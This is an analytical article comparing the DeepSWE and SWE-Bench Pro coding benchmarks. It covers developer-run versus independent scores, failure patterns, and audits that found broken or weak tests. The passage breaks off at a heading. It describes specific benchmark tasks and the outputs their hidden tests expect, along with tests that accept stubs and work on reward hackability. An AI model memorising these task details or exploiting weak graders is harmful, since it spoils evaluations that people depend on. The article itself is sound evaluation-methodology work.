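GPT-5.5's lead on DeepSWE did not extend to SWE-Bench Pro, where it scored well below Claude by the companies' own figures. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, from OpenAI's launch materials, and Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and Fable 5 at 80.0%, both from Anthropic's documentation.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro depend heavily on who measured them, so accounts that don't name the source can seem to contradict one another. The table lists the companies' figures, those from CAIS, which ran every model in the same bare harness, and Datacurve's results on DeepSWE.

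| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, its developer | SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS | DeepSWE, Datacurve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | – | 70% (v1.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | – | 58% (v1.0), 59% (v1.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | – | 70% (v1.0), 67% (v1.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 56% (v1.0), 52% (v1.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | – |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by four points in their developers' figures but trails it by six in CAIS's. Only the testers and their setups differed between the two sets of figures.

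Datacurve's complaint that the leading models were too close together on SWE-Bench Pro also looks weaker. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are spread over 21 points there, by the developers' figures, but only 11 in version 1.1 of DeepSWE. The two benchmarks differ mainly in how they order these models. SWE-Bench Pro's order isn't obviously the right one, since part of the difference could come from its grading errors or from the answers Datacurve says Claude copied.

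Two newer tests that neither Scale AI nor Datacurve made are more useful here. One is APEX-SWE, run by the data company Mercor, which tests how well models connect systems and diagnose problems in them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives results of 9 June for GPT-5.5 at xhigh and Opus 4.7 at max, the same settings as in the DeepSWE launch table. GPT-5.5 scored 40.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 41.3%, each with a margin of error of more than six points. Fable 5 scored 65.5%.

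The other comes from Snorkel AI (2026), which also sells training data. Opus 4.8 scored 33.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the part of Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench in which agents have to design and build something. The company calls its measure the "tasteful solve rate", which suggests that the score depends on more than whether the code works.

GPT-5.5's large lead over Claude Opus therefore appears on DeepSWE but not on these other tests. This doesn't make the DeepSWE result wrong. The benchmark gives agents long feature requests and fails them if they miss a single requirement, and GPT-5.5 may well be unusually good at meeting every requirement. But readers of the launch headlines could easily have thought that a result about this one kind of task applied to programming in general.

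### From June to November

Newer models soon passed GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.7%. By November several competitors had reported higher scores. Most of the entries below come from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a web page that records who ran each test.

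| Model | Pass rate, v1.1 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | Moonshot AI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | Datacurve |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5% | Datacurve |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | Datacurve |

Every score above GPT-6 Astra's in this table comes from the company that made the model. In the Datacurve runs alone, OpenAI was still first in late September, with a different model and a lead of 0.3 points.

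A company that tests its own model can choose the conditions. Google DeepMind used mini-swe-agent, as Datacurve does, and ran its model at the highest setting. Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Anthropic averaged five runs of Fable 5.2 and didn't name its harness. Alibaba's Qwen team tried one of its models in both Claude Code and mini-swe-agent and reported the better result, which came from mini-swe-agent. Each of these choices is defensible, but together they make a gap of two or three points between companies impossible to interpret.

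Headlines tend to omit this distinction. When Meta announced 75.4% for an earlier model in September, Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) pointed out that Datacurve's public leaderboard didn't include the result. Meta's number may be accurate, but it doesn't give the model a place on the leaderboard alongside GPT-6 Astra.

Models released in the autumn may also have trained on the published reference solutions, which the launch models could not have done. These results contain no evidence that any autumn model did.

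### The leaders are clustering again

OpenAI's September table also lists Claude Opus 5, at 73.7%. The best entries from three companies were then within 0.4 points of each other, with GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%. That gap is about two attempts out of 452. After four months, DeepSWE had the same crowding at the top that Datacurve had criticized in SWE-Bench Pro.

The three models are probably not equally good, even though DeepSWE puts Gemini 3.8 Flash level with GPT-6 Astra. In the same OpenAI table, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of longer work at the command line, while Opus 5 scores 52.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 19.1%. The two benchmarks cover different work, so their results needn't agree exactly, but they test closely related skills, and DeepSWE doesn't reflect the gap of nearly 39 points between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

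Newer models also no longer reliably beat older ones on DeepSWE. In the table, Claude Fable 5 scores 69.9% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scores 67.4%, although Fable 5.1 leads by 11 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The drop on DeepSWE is small enough to be noise, which makes it hard to use the benchmark to measure progress between models this strong.

This was likely from the beginning, because the best model started at 70%, leaving only 30 points to gain. Some of those points may belong to tasks that no correct solution can pass. Meta's 79.0% shows that the highest achievable score is above the mid-70s, but how far above is unknown.

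DeepSWE still separates weaker models well. LLM Reference tracks 32 models on version 1.1, with scores from 42.2% to 79.0%. The benchmark is more useful for choosing between cheap models than between the most expensive ones.

### Who adopted the benchmark, and for how long

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adopted DeepSWE within weeks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported that the company had replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in both its general Intelligence Index and its Coding Agent Index. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* dates the coding index's change to June, when that index was about a month old. DeepSWE was one of the index's three parts.

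Epoch AI also added the benchmark to its public database, but it used Datacurve's scores, so its chart does not independently confirm them. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, runs coding agents for its index.

AI companies began reporting DeepSWE scores when they launched new models. By November, LLM Reference had recorded first-party results from the American companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Meituan and Alibaba. Few benchmarks from small startups spread so quickly. It probably helped that the tasks and harness were free to download, and that OpenAI had stopped recommending the obvious alternative.

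Artificial Analysis dropped DeepSWE from its coding index in October, about four months after adding it, and replaced it with FrontierCode. This benchmark, from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The timing suggests that the crowding at the top of DeepSWE contributed to the switch. DeepSWE's tasks could also end up in future training data, a risk FrontierCode avoids because Cognition doesn't publish its tasks.

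The AI companies' main product pages have moved in the same direction. For coding, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows two newer tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. The five models it compares score between 32.4% and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic also ran DeepSWE on Fable 5.2, but the 74.3% score is in the model's longer technical documentation. Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 4 leaves out DeepSWE too. The top score on SWE-sweep, one of the coding tests it uses instead, is 9.6%.

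## What did the models get wrong on DeepSWE?

Pass rates don't show why models failed, so Datacurve picked 30 of the 113 tasks at random for a closer look. It took three rollouts of each task from ten configurations (models at particular effort settings), or about 90 rollouts per configuration. It did the same with 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

An LLM judge then used the reference solution and the agent's work to classify each rollout as solved or not, and labelled the cause of each failure. For example, MISSED_REQUIREMENT means that the solution lacks something the prompt asked for. The reference solution makes such gaps easier to detect, but it could also lead the judge to treat one programmer's design choice as a requirement. VentureBeat points out that a model, not human reviewers, assigned these labels.

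DeepSWE's prompts contain many requirements that a model can miss. *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* rates 45 of the tasks "intricate" (with many interacting rules and special cases), 53 "involved" and 15 "moderate".

### Claude often did half of a two-part request

Claude models missed stated requirements more often than any other family. Typically the prompt asked for the same behaviour in two places, and Claude added it in only one. Datacurve calls this pattern "one branch shipped".

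One of its examples is a Claude Opus 4.7 rollout on a task about "state data", almost certainly the one that Harbor lists publicly as `python-statemachine-state-data-scoping`. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states. An online order might be "unpaid", "paid" or "shipped". The python-statemachine library has two engines for moving between states. The synchronous engine finishes each step before it starts the next. The asynchronous engine lets the program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a payment service.

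The new feature had to work in both engines, but Opus 4.7 added it only to the synchronous one. This invented sketch shows the mistake in a much simpler form:

```python
class SyncEngine:
    def enter(self, state):
        self.data = create_data(state)    # the new feature
        run_callbacks(state)

class AsyncEngine:
    async def enter(self, state):
        await run_callbacks(state)        # the feature is missing
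```

The synchronous half was correct, so a programmer who never used the asynchronous engine wouldn't notice a problem. A reviewer who did notice could probably fix it quickly by copying the approach to the asynchronous half. But the rollout scores zero, just as it would if the agent had produced nothing useful.

In Datacurve's second example, the task required two calls (uses of a function), and Opus 4.7's code made three. An extra call may not change the final result, but it matters if each call sends an email or charges a customer. Here the code does too much instead of leaving something out. A judge could reasonably label this either a missed requirement or an ordinary bug.

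### Two-thirds of which rollouts?

About two-thirds of the Claude rollouts that the judge tagged MISSED_REQUIREMENT followed the "one branch shipped" pattern. In a later talk, Shi said Datacurve had seen the pattern in "roughly two out of three Claude rollouts" across all its trials, which is a much stronger claim.

That claim can't be true of Opus 4.7. If two-thirds of its rollouts had left out part of the request, no more than a third could have deserved to pass, but Opus 4.7 passed 54% of the time on the full benchmark. The claim could be true of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed 32% of the time, but only if nearly all of its failures left out part of the request.

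The correct figure implies a much lower rate. Opus 4.7 failed 46% of its attempts. Even if every failure had been a missed requirement, and two-thirds of them had followed the pattern, the pattern would have appeared in about 31% of all its attempts. The true share is probably lower, because models also fail for other reasons.

The two-thirds figure may also depend heavily on which tasks Datacurve sampled. If only five of the 30 tasks required parallel behaviours, two Claude models with three attempts each could produce up to 30 failures of this kind. Another random sample might contain two such tasks, or ten. The pattern is probably real, since it fits several rollouts and is easy to recognise in the code, but "two-thirds" is a rough estimate of how common it is.

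The finding surprised Shi, because he and other developers he had talked to thought Claude was good at understanding what they wanted. Claude also explored the repositories very thoroughly, but an agent can read every relevant file and still forget the second half of a request by the time it writes the code. The finding and the developers' impression could both be accurate, because in everyday use a programmer can ask for the missing half, whereas a DeepSWE rollout ends when the agent submits.

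### GPT models followed the prompt more closely

GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of missed requirements of any configuration, and Shi ranks GPT-5.4 second. He says both read the prompt literally and tend to keep a project's existing conventions and function signatures (the names and inputs other code uses to call a function).

GPT-5.5's low rate of missed requirements is partly due to its high score. It passed 70% of its attempts, so it had fewer failures for the judge to tag. Comparing GPT-5.4 with Opus 4.7 gives better evidence of a real difference between the families, because their pass rates are almost the same, at 56% and 54%. At those rates, each would have failed about 40 of 90 rollouts. If GPT-5.4 still missed fewer requirements, more of its failures must have had other causes, such as bugs in code that addressed every requirement in the prompt.

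The order of the two GPT models is less certain. Suppose the judge had tagged 10% of GPT-5.5's rollouts and 15% of GPT-5.4's. With 90 rollouts each, that five-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Datacurve also found that GPT tended to interpret a task's prompt the same way on each attempt. This suggests that its accuracy in following instructions is consistent and not due to luck on a few runs. But when its interpretation is wrong, all three attempts are likely to fail, and running the model again won't help much. A less consistent model has a better chance of succeeding on a second try.

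Consistency also makes the sample less informative, as with the pass rates. If a model's three attempts at each task always agree, its 90 rollouts give only as much information as 30 independent ones. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the margin of error is about 10 points with 90 independent rollouts and 18 with 30. Each model's real margin is between these figures, and is probably closer to 18 for the GPT models than for less consistent ones.

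### Why did the models test their work less on SWE-Bench Pro?

An agent that has fixed the recipe website might add a test to check that "2h" gives 120 and run it before submitting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran tests in more than 80% of their DeepSWE rollouts, using the project's testing tools, although the prompts didn't ask for tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.7 did so in 28% of rollouts and GPT-5.4 in 18%.

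The drop from 80% to 28% is far too large to be chance. Its margin of error is about 21 points even if each model's 90 rollouts count as only 30 independent ones. But the 10-point difference between the two models on SWE-Bench Pro could be chance, because its margin of error is about 12 points even if all 90 rollouts are independent.

Datacurve attributes the drop to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt, which tells agents that they "should not modify the testing logic or any of the tests". Read literally, this only forbids changing existing tests, so an agent could still add new ones in a separate file. But a cautious agent may take it as a request to avoid testing altogether.

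The two sets of rollouts differ in their tasks as well as their prompts. Almost all DeepSWE tasks ask for a new feature, which a project's existing tests can't check, so an agent has a good reason to write its own. SWE-Bench Pro includes more bug fixes, and its solutions are much shorter. Some of its agents may also have had finished tests available. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the forum software NodeBB shows administrators the wrong email status for users. The task's setup commands restore NodeBB to the starting commit and then copy in two test files from the later commit that contains the fix. If those commands run before the agent starts, it has less need to write its own tests.

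Datacurve could have separated these explanations by running the same SWE-Bench Pro tasks with and without the sentence about tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues describe a similar experiment in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026). They ran four models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with mini-swe-agent and changed only the prompt, telling two models to write at least one new test file and the other two not to write any. The shares after each change come from adding up their task counts.

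| Model | New instruction | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 0.6% → 65% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62% → 97% | 74.2% → 73.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 97% → 30% | 63.4% → 60.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 89% → 15% | 60.0% → 58.2% |

A prompt alone can therefore cause a drop as large as the one Datacurve saw. But Chen and colleagues gave a much stronger instruction than SWE-Bench Pro does. They removed the harness's usual advice to test edge cases and prohibited new test files and scripts. A sentence telling models not to modify tests might have a weaker effect.

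GPT-5.2's result also gives reason to doubt that the prompt explains everything. It wrote new test files for only three of the 500 tasks, even though the standard prompt recommends testing. GPT-5.4 may have different habits, but if it shares some of GPT-5.2's, it might have written few tests on SWE-Bench Pro whatever the prompt said. The two studies also count different things. Chen and colleagues looked for new Python files with typical test names, so they could have missed tests that GPT-5.2 added to an existing file or checks it ran from the command line.

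The SWE-Bench Pro prompt probably accounts for much of the drop, but nobody has measured how much of the drop would remain if the tasks were the same.

### Do better models write more tests?

Shi says stronger models tend to test their own work more. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote tests much less often than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and they passed only 5% and 10% of their attempts. The Gemini models may have written fewer tests because they struggled with the features and never reached the point where testing made sense, so the lack of testing may not be why they failed. Both models also come from Google, so the difference could reflect how Google's models generally behave and have little to do with their strength.

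Chen and colleagues found no such tendency with the standard prompt. Among the three best models they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83% of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro for 62% and GPT-5.2 for 0.6%. The three weaker models, Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2 and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, each did so for at least 89%. Each model wrote tests about as often for the tasks it solved as for those it didn't. How often a model writes tests seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is.

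VentureBeat suggests that SWE-Bench Pro's prompt lowered scores by discouraging models from writing tests, which it considers useful. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, none of the four changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant. The two models told not to write tests solved 13 and 9 fewer tasks out of 500, so testing may have helped slightly or not at all. They also cost much less to run, as Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer input tokens per task and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 33% fewer.

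Tests might help more on DeepSWE, where the solutions are much longer and an agent can't check them as easily by rereading them. But it also matters what the tests check. In the study by Chen and colleagues, every model's test files contained more print statements that showed the agent a value than assertions, which fail automatically if a value is wrong. On tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 25 such print statements and five assertions.

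Neither kind of check is likely to catch a missed requirement, which was Claude's most common mistake. Opus 4.7 wrote tests in more than 80% of its DeepSWE rollouts, yet Claude models missed more requirements than any others. An agent that forgets the asynchronous engine will probably not write a test for it either, so its tests can all pass with that requirement unmet.

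## Does SWE-Bench Pro misgrade a third of attempts?

Datacurve also used the rollouts it had reviewed, about 900 per benchmark, to check how accurate each benchmark's grading was. It compared the LLM judge's verdict on each rollout with the verifier's. The verdicts differed on 32% of the SWE-Bench Pro rollouts and 1.4% of the DeepSWE rollouts.

### 8.5% and 24% of what?

According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. DeepSWE's figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. Most readers would conclude that a correct solution to a SWE-Bench Pro task has a 24% chance of being rejected.

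That can't be right if Datacurve's totals are correct. The overall error rate would be a weighted average of the rates for correct and wrong solutions, so it would fall between 8.5% and 24%. But Datacurve's total is 32%, which is roughly the sum of the two. DeepSWE's 0.3% and 1.1% also add up to its total of 1.4%. The published percentages therefore appear to be shares of all trials.

The difference is large. Suppose there are 1,000 trials and the verifier accepts 500 of them (an invented number, chosen for simplicity). If 8.5% of all trials are false positives and 24% are false negatives, the results are:

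| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says correct | 415 | 240 | 655 |
| Judge says wrong | 85 | 260 | 345 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A correct solution now has a 37% chance of failing (240 out of 655), and a wrong one has a 25% chance of passing (85 out of 345). Almost half of the solutions that fail are correct. Under the mistaken reading, the verifier would reject only about 157 of the 655 correct solutions and accept about 29 of the 345 wrong ones, so its total error rate would be 19%.

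The exact chances depend on how many trials the verifier accepts. If it accepted 600, they would be 32% and 35%. But if the judge is right, SWE-Bench Pro is worse than VentureBeat's wording suggests either way.

### Four faults

Datacurve gives an example of each fault. The first comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes, and repeats the `split_units` problem. The tests import a private helper from the project's own fix, so an agent failed for putting the same logic directly into the code that needed it.

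A task from flipt, a server for switching software features on and off, lacks some of the fixtures (files of sample data) that its tests read, so even a correct solution can fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes Scale AI's repaired version of the benchmark, reports a related problem in flipt. A correct solution to one task has to update a fixture that the hidden tests also change. The old verifier then couldn't add its tests, and the solution failed before any of them ran. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this kind of conflict.

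In a task from the web browser qutebrowser, the verdict depends on tests unrelated to the requested change. Dan and colleagues removed 16 tasks with a similar weakness. Those tasks listed a whole file of tests as required, so one unreliable test in that file could fail a correct solution.

The remaining example, also from vuls, is a false positive. The tests are so weak that they accept a stub, a placeholder with the right name that doesn't do the work. Dan and colleagues describe how this can happen in a flipt task about a cache, which stores results so that a program needn't fetch them again. That task's tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so they pass a cache that never stores anything and always reports that it is empty.

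These faults got past human reviewers. Deng and colleagues had a professional engineer review every problem in the original benchmark, remove ambiguous tests and confirm that the problem was solvable. An engineer who has the reference solution can easily confirm that it passes, but will find it much harder to think of other correct solutions that might fail the tests.

### Is the judge right?

Datacurve's sample of 30 tasks is too small to estimate the disagreement rate precisely. An unfair test tends to reject every correct attempt at its task, so the 30 rollouts of a task are far from independent. Eight tasks with unfair tests could produce nearly all the false negatives if agents usually solved those tasks correctly. Treating each task, rather than each rollout, as one observation gives a margin of error of about 17 points, so the rate for the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere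 from 15% to 49%. Even 15% would be far above DeepSWE's 1.4%.

The judge can also be wrong. It might reject a good solution because it looks different from the reference solution, which would make Datacurve's count of false negatives too low. It might also approve code that looks right but breaks when it runs, which would make the count too high.

Errors of the latter kind are well documented. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write extra tests to block wrong solutions and a judge decide whether each test would work. When Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, six failed on the correct solution and only one clearly worked as intended. The judge had correctly identified what the tests were meant to check but missed that they asserted the wrong thing or couldn't run. Judging a test differs from judging a solution, but both require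 the model to predict what code will do without running it.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a human check of 15 solutions that had passed their tests but that language models had labelled wrong. Two authors reviewed them without seeing the models' verdicts. One judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12. If Datacurve's judge were about as reliable, its 8.5% figure for false positives would fall to 6% or 7%.

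The choice of judge also matters. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find tasks whose tests demand unstated details. Of the tasks that people had already judged sound, Claude wrongly flagged 4% and GPT 18%. Showing the models the reference solution made little difference to their accuracy but made them agree more often. This makes access to the reference less of a concern, although the models were judging tasks, not individual solutions.

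Judges can also be too lenient about tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task that asks programmers to mark a feature as outdated. The tests require a warning with exact wording that the task never mentions. Human annotators considered the tests inadequate, but a language model without guidance from earlier cases approved them.

### A check that runs the code

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by requiring a failed test as proof. For every solution that had passed a benchmark, a model compared the code with the prompt and wrote tests for any requirements the code might have missed. It kept a test only if the reference solution passed it. Another model then checked that the prompt asked for the behaviour being tested.

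Yao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and refuted 219 of its 751 passes. That is 29% of the passes and 15% of all 1,462 trials. The 15% is the figure comparable to Datacurve's 8.5%, and by this measure Datacurve's judge found only about half of the false positives.

The standard is strict, since one failed requirement refutes an otherwise fine solution. A maintainer might well have merged some of the 219. A language model decided which requirements the prompt implied, so this check also involves judgement. But every refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun.

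Yao and colleagues also refuted the passes given to 20% of DeepSWE's trials, whereas Datacurve's judge had found false passes in only 0.3%. The judge and DeepSWE's verifier disagreed on only 1.4% of the trials that Datacurve reviewed, so their error rates can't differ by more than 1.4 points. If the verifier was wrong on 20% of those trials, the judge must have made the same mistake on at least 18.6%.

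The same arithmetic gives a rough minimum for SWE-Bench Pro. Whenever the judge and the verifier disagree, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 32%. If the judge was wrong on 18.6% of trials there too, the verifier was wrong on at least 13%. That is still a lot, but well short of a third. The judge may have done better on SWE-Bench Pro, where solutions are much shorter and easier to read, in which case the minimum would be higher.

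Datacurve has an interest in the result, which is another reason for caution. It chose the tasks at random and used the same judge for both benchmarks, which limits how much it could have skewed the result. But a judge that checks solutions against the prompt will agree more often with tests that someone has also checked against the prompt, as Datacurve had done for DeepSWE. That checking is an advantage of DeepSWE, but it doesn't show that the tests catch every wrong solution.

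### What other auditors found

Complaints about SWE-Bench Pro's grading are older than DeepSWE. In February 2026, a day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, an independent reviewer published an audit, done with Claude's help, of 100 randomly chosen tasks. One of the main complaints was lenient tests. For example, one NodeBB task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

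The same audit found a flipt task whose tests require a wrong answer. The project's `IsNotOneOf` operator should return true when a value is missing from a list, but a programmer had mistakenly made it behave like its opposite, `IsOneOf`. The project later corrected this, but the benchmark took its tests from the faulty version. They check whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and they expect the answer "false", so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

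The reviewer also objected to the lists of requirements that Scale AI had added to make the tests fair. Many of the lists went far beyond what the tests check and described details of the project's own solution. Another user later went through the whole public set and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The user raised this with the maintainers but received no answer.

OpenAI's audit carried more weight because OpenAI had recommended the benchmark. The audit was published on 8 July 2026, six weeks after Datacurve's, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says an automated filter first checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways.

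In one review, AI agents examined each task several times. They could open the repository and run the tests, so they could tell whether the surrounding code answered a question that the prompt left open. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, classing 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

In the other, five experienced software engineers assessed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the prompt, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI summarized the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

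The engineers and the agents differed most over weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests are easy to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong when an incomplete solution passes.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of OpenAI's examples, a task from the Open Library project in which the agent has to turn entries in a table of contents into text. The prompt's example begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the example exactly will fail.

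This is better evidence than Datacurve's, since people examined each flagged task and some reviewers could run the code. But nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. OpenAI also had something to gain, because its models trailed Anthropic's on SWE-Bench Pro when it withdrew its support, and it released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week. But it also had to admit that its February advice was wrong.

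### Why 30% of tasks isn't 30% of attempts

OpenAI's 30% and Datacurve's 32% look like two measurements of the same thing. But OpenAI counted tasks, and Datacurve counted trials.

A broken task doesn't misgrade every attempt. Tests that are too strict still correctly fail wrong solutions, and they pass a correct one if it happens to match the original programmer's choices. Tests that are too weak misgrade only bad solutions. Models can pass many broken tasks. OpenAI reported that the best score on the public set had reached 80.3%, which would have been impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution.

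Researchers have measured both quantities on the older SWE-bench Verified, and they differ widely. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 117 of its 500 tasks, or 23%, for overly strict tests. A model then loosened those tests, removing only requirements that the task description did not specify. The researchers regraded 2,186 failed solutions by the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard, and 1,331 passed. Those agents had made 15,000 attempts in total, so loosening the tests for 23% of the tasks changed the grades of about 9% of the attempts.

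Some of those 1,331 solutions are probably wrong. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions also passed, many apparently because the test was now too weak. The 9% is therefore more likely too high than too low for the flagged tasks.

Similarly, many tasks have tests that could accept a wrong solution but rarely do. Rajan sampled 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found 14, or 29%, that accepted at least one deliberately wrong solution. But Yao and colleagues refuted only 61 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,000 attempts on that benchmark, or 6%.

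The two published figures for SWE-Bench Pro therefore agree less closely than they seem to. If 30% of its tasks were broken and the rest were sound, the verifier could misgrade at most 30% of the trials, even if it misgraded every attempt at a broken task. Datacurve's 32% is above that limit. Its random sample may have contained a larger share of broken tasks than the full benchmark, OpenAI's filter may have missed some, or the judge may have been wrong about some of the solutions. All three are likely to some extent.

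The other studies allow a separate estimate. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 258 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, or 35%, for strict tests. If flagged tasks misgrade attempts as often as they do on SWE-bench Verified, about 13% of trials are false negatives. Adding Yao and colleagues' 15% for false positives brings the total to about 28%.

| Study | What it counted | Result on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
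| Datacurve | Trials on which judge and verifier disagree | 32% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tasks with overly strict tests | 35% |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing trials that miss a requirement | 29% of passes, 15% of trials |

So "a third of attempts" may be roughly right, though probably somewhat too high. Datacurve seems to have been less accurate about the kind of error. It reported nearly three false negatives for each false positive, while the estimate above has about equal numbers of both. The 13% is a rough guess because it borrows a ratio from another benchmark, and Aggarwal and Hu couldn't measure how often their judges wrongly flag a SWE-Bench Pro task. The 15% comes from a single model at medium effort. Weaker models submit more wrong solutions and could easily have a different mix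 of errors.

### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI doesn't appear to have responded directly to Datacurve's 32% estimate. Its most substantial response is SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it released with the AI company Reflection AI in October 2026. The accompanying paper cites OpenAI's estimate but not Datacurve's. As of October, Scale AI's page for the original benchmark still described the human checks on its tests and didn't mention any of the audits.

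Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks individually and removed another 89, which leaves 642. They also rewrote the shared grading code for all of them. The table counts each task once, under the fault that its main change addressed.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the prompt doesn't mention | 119 | 22 |
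| Prompt gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |

In total, 66% of the tasks had to be repaired or removed, but not all of them were broken. Many of the 228 changes in the first row only stopped the verifier from running a project's entire test suite, which had sometimes made it run out of time or memory. Excluding the first and last rows leaves 212 tasks with a faulty prompt or faulty tests, or 29% of the benchmark, which is very close to OpenAI's estimate.

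Language models helped find the faults, flagging 200 tasks in the last round of auditing. A human auditor reviewed some of these flags. Contracted engineers then checked each flag against the files and rejected those on 45 of the tasks. More than half of the rejected flags were for prompts that supposedly gave away the solution. The engineers spent 404 hours on this work, which is too long for a benchmark maker to repeat it after every complaint.

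To test a rewritten prompt, Dan and colleagues gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the new prompt only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than an LLM judge's opinion. It shows that someone can pass without knowing how the original programmer solved the task, though it can't prove that every correct solution will pass.

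If a test required a detail missing from the prompt, they usually added it to the prompt, and they didn't adjust tests to match the prompts. One vuls task, for example, involved listing the applications on a Mac. The old prompt led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", and no configuration had ever solved the task. Once the prompt mentioned removing the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried succeeded.

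Where the tests were too weak, the engineers generally removed the task instead of writing new tests. This loses some good tasks, but new tests can make the grading too strict again. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of SWE-ABS, a tool that strengthens the tests of SWE-bench Verified, checked the tests they had added and found some tied to details of the reference solution in 53 of the 500 tasks. They had to revise or delete those tests. V2 probably still contains weak tests that nobody flagged, since the check with an independent engineer can only reveal tests that are too strict.

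On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5%. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems compared, solves 87.2%. This suggests that by the autumn, most of the best models' remaining failures on the original benchmark were caused by flaws in the benchmark. But the new prompts contain more information than the old ones, and the models may have seen the projects' solutions in training, which the repair can't undo.

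### Could bad grading explain Claude's lead?

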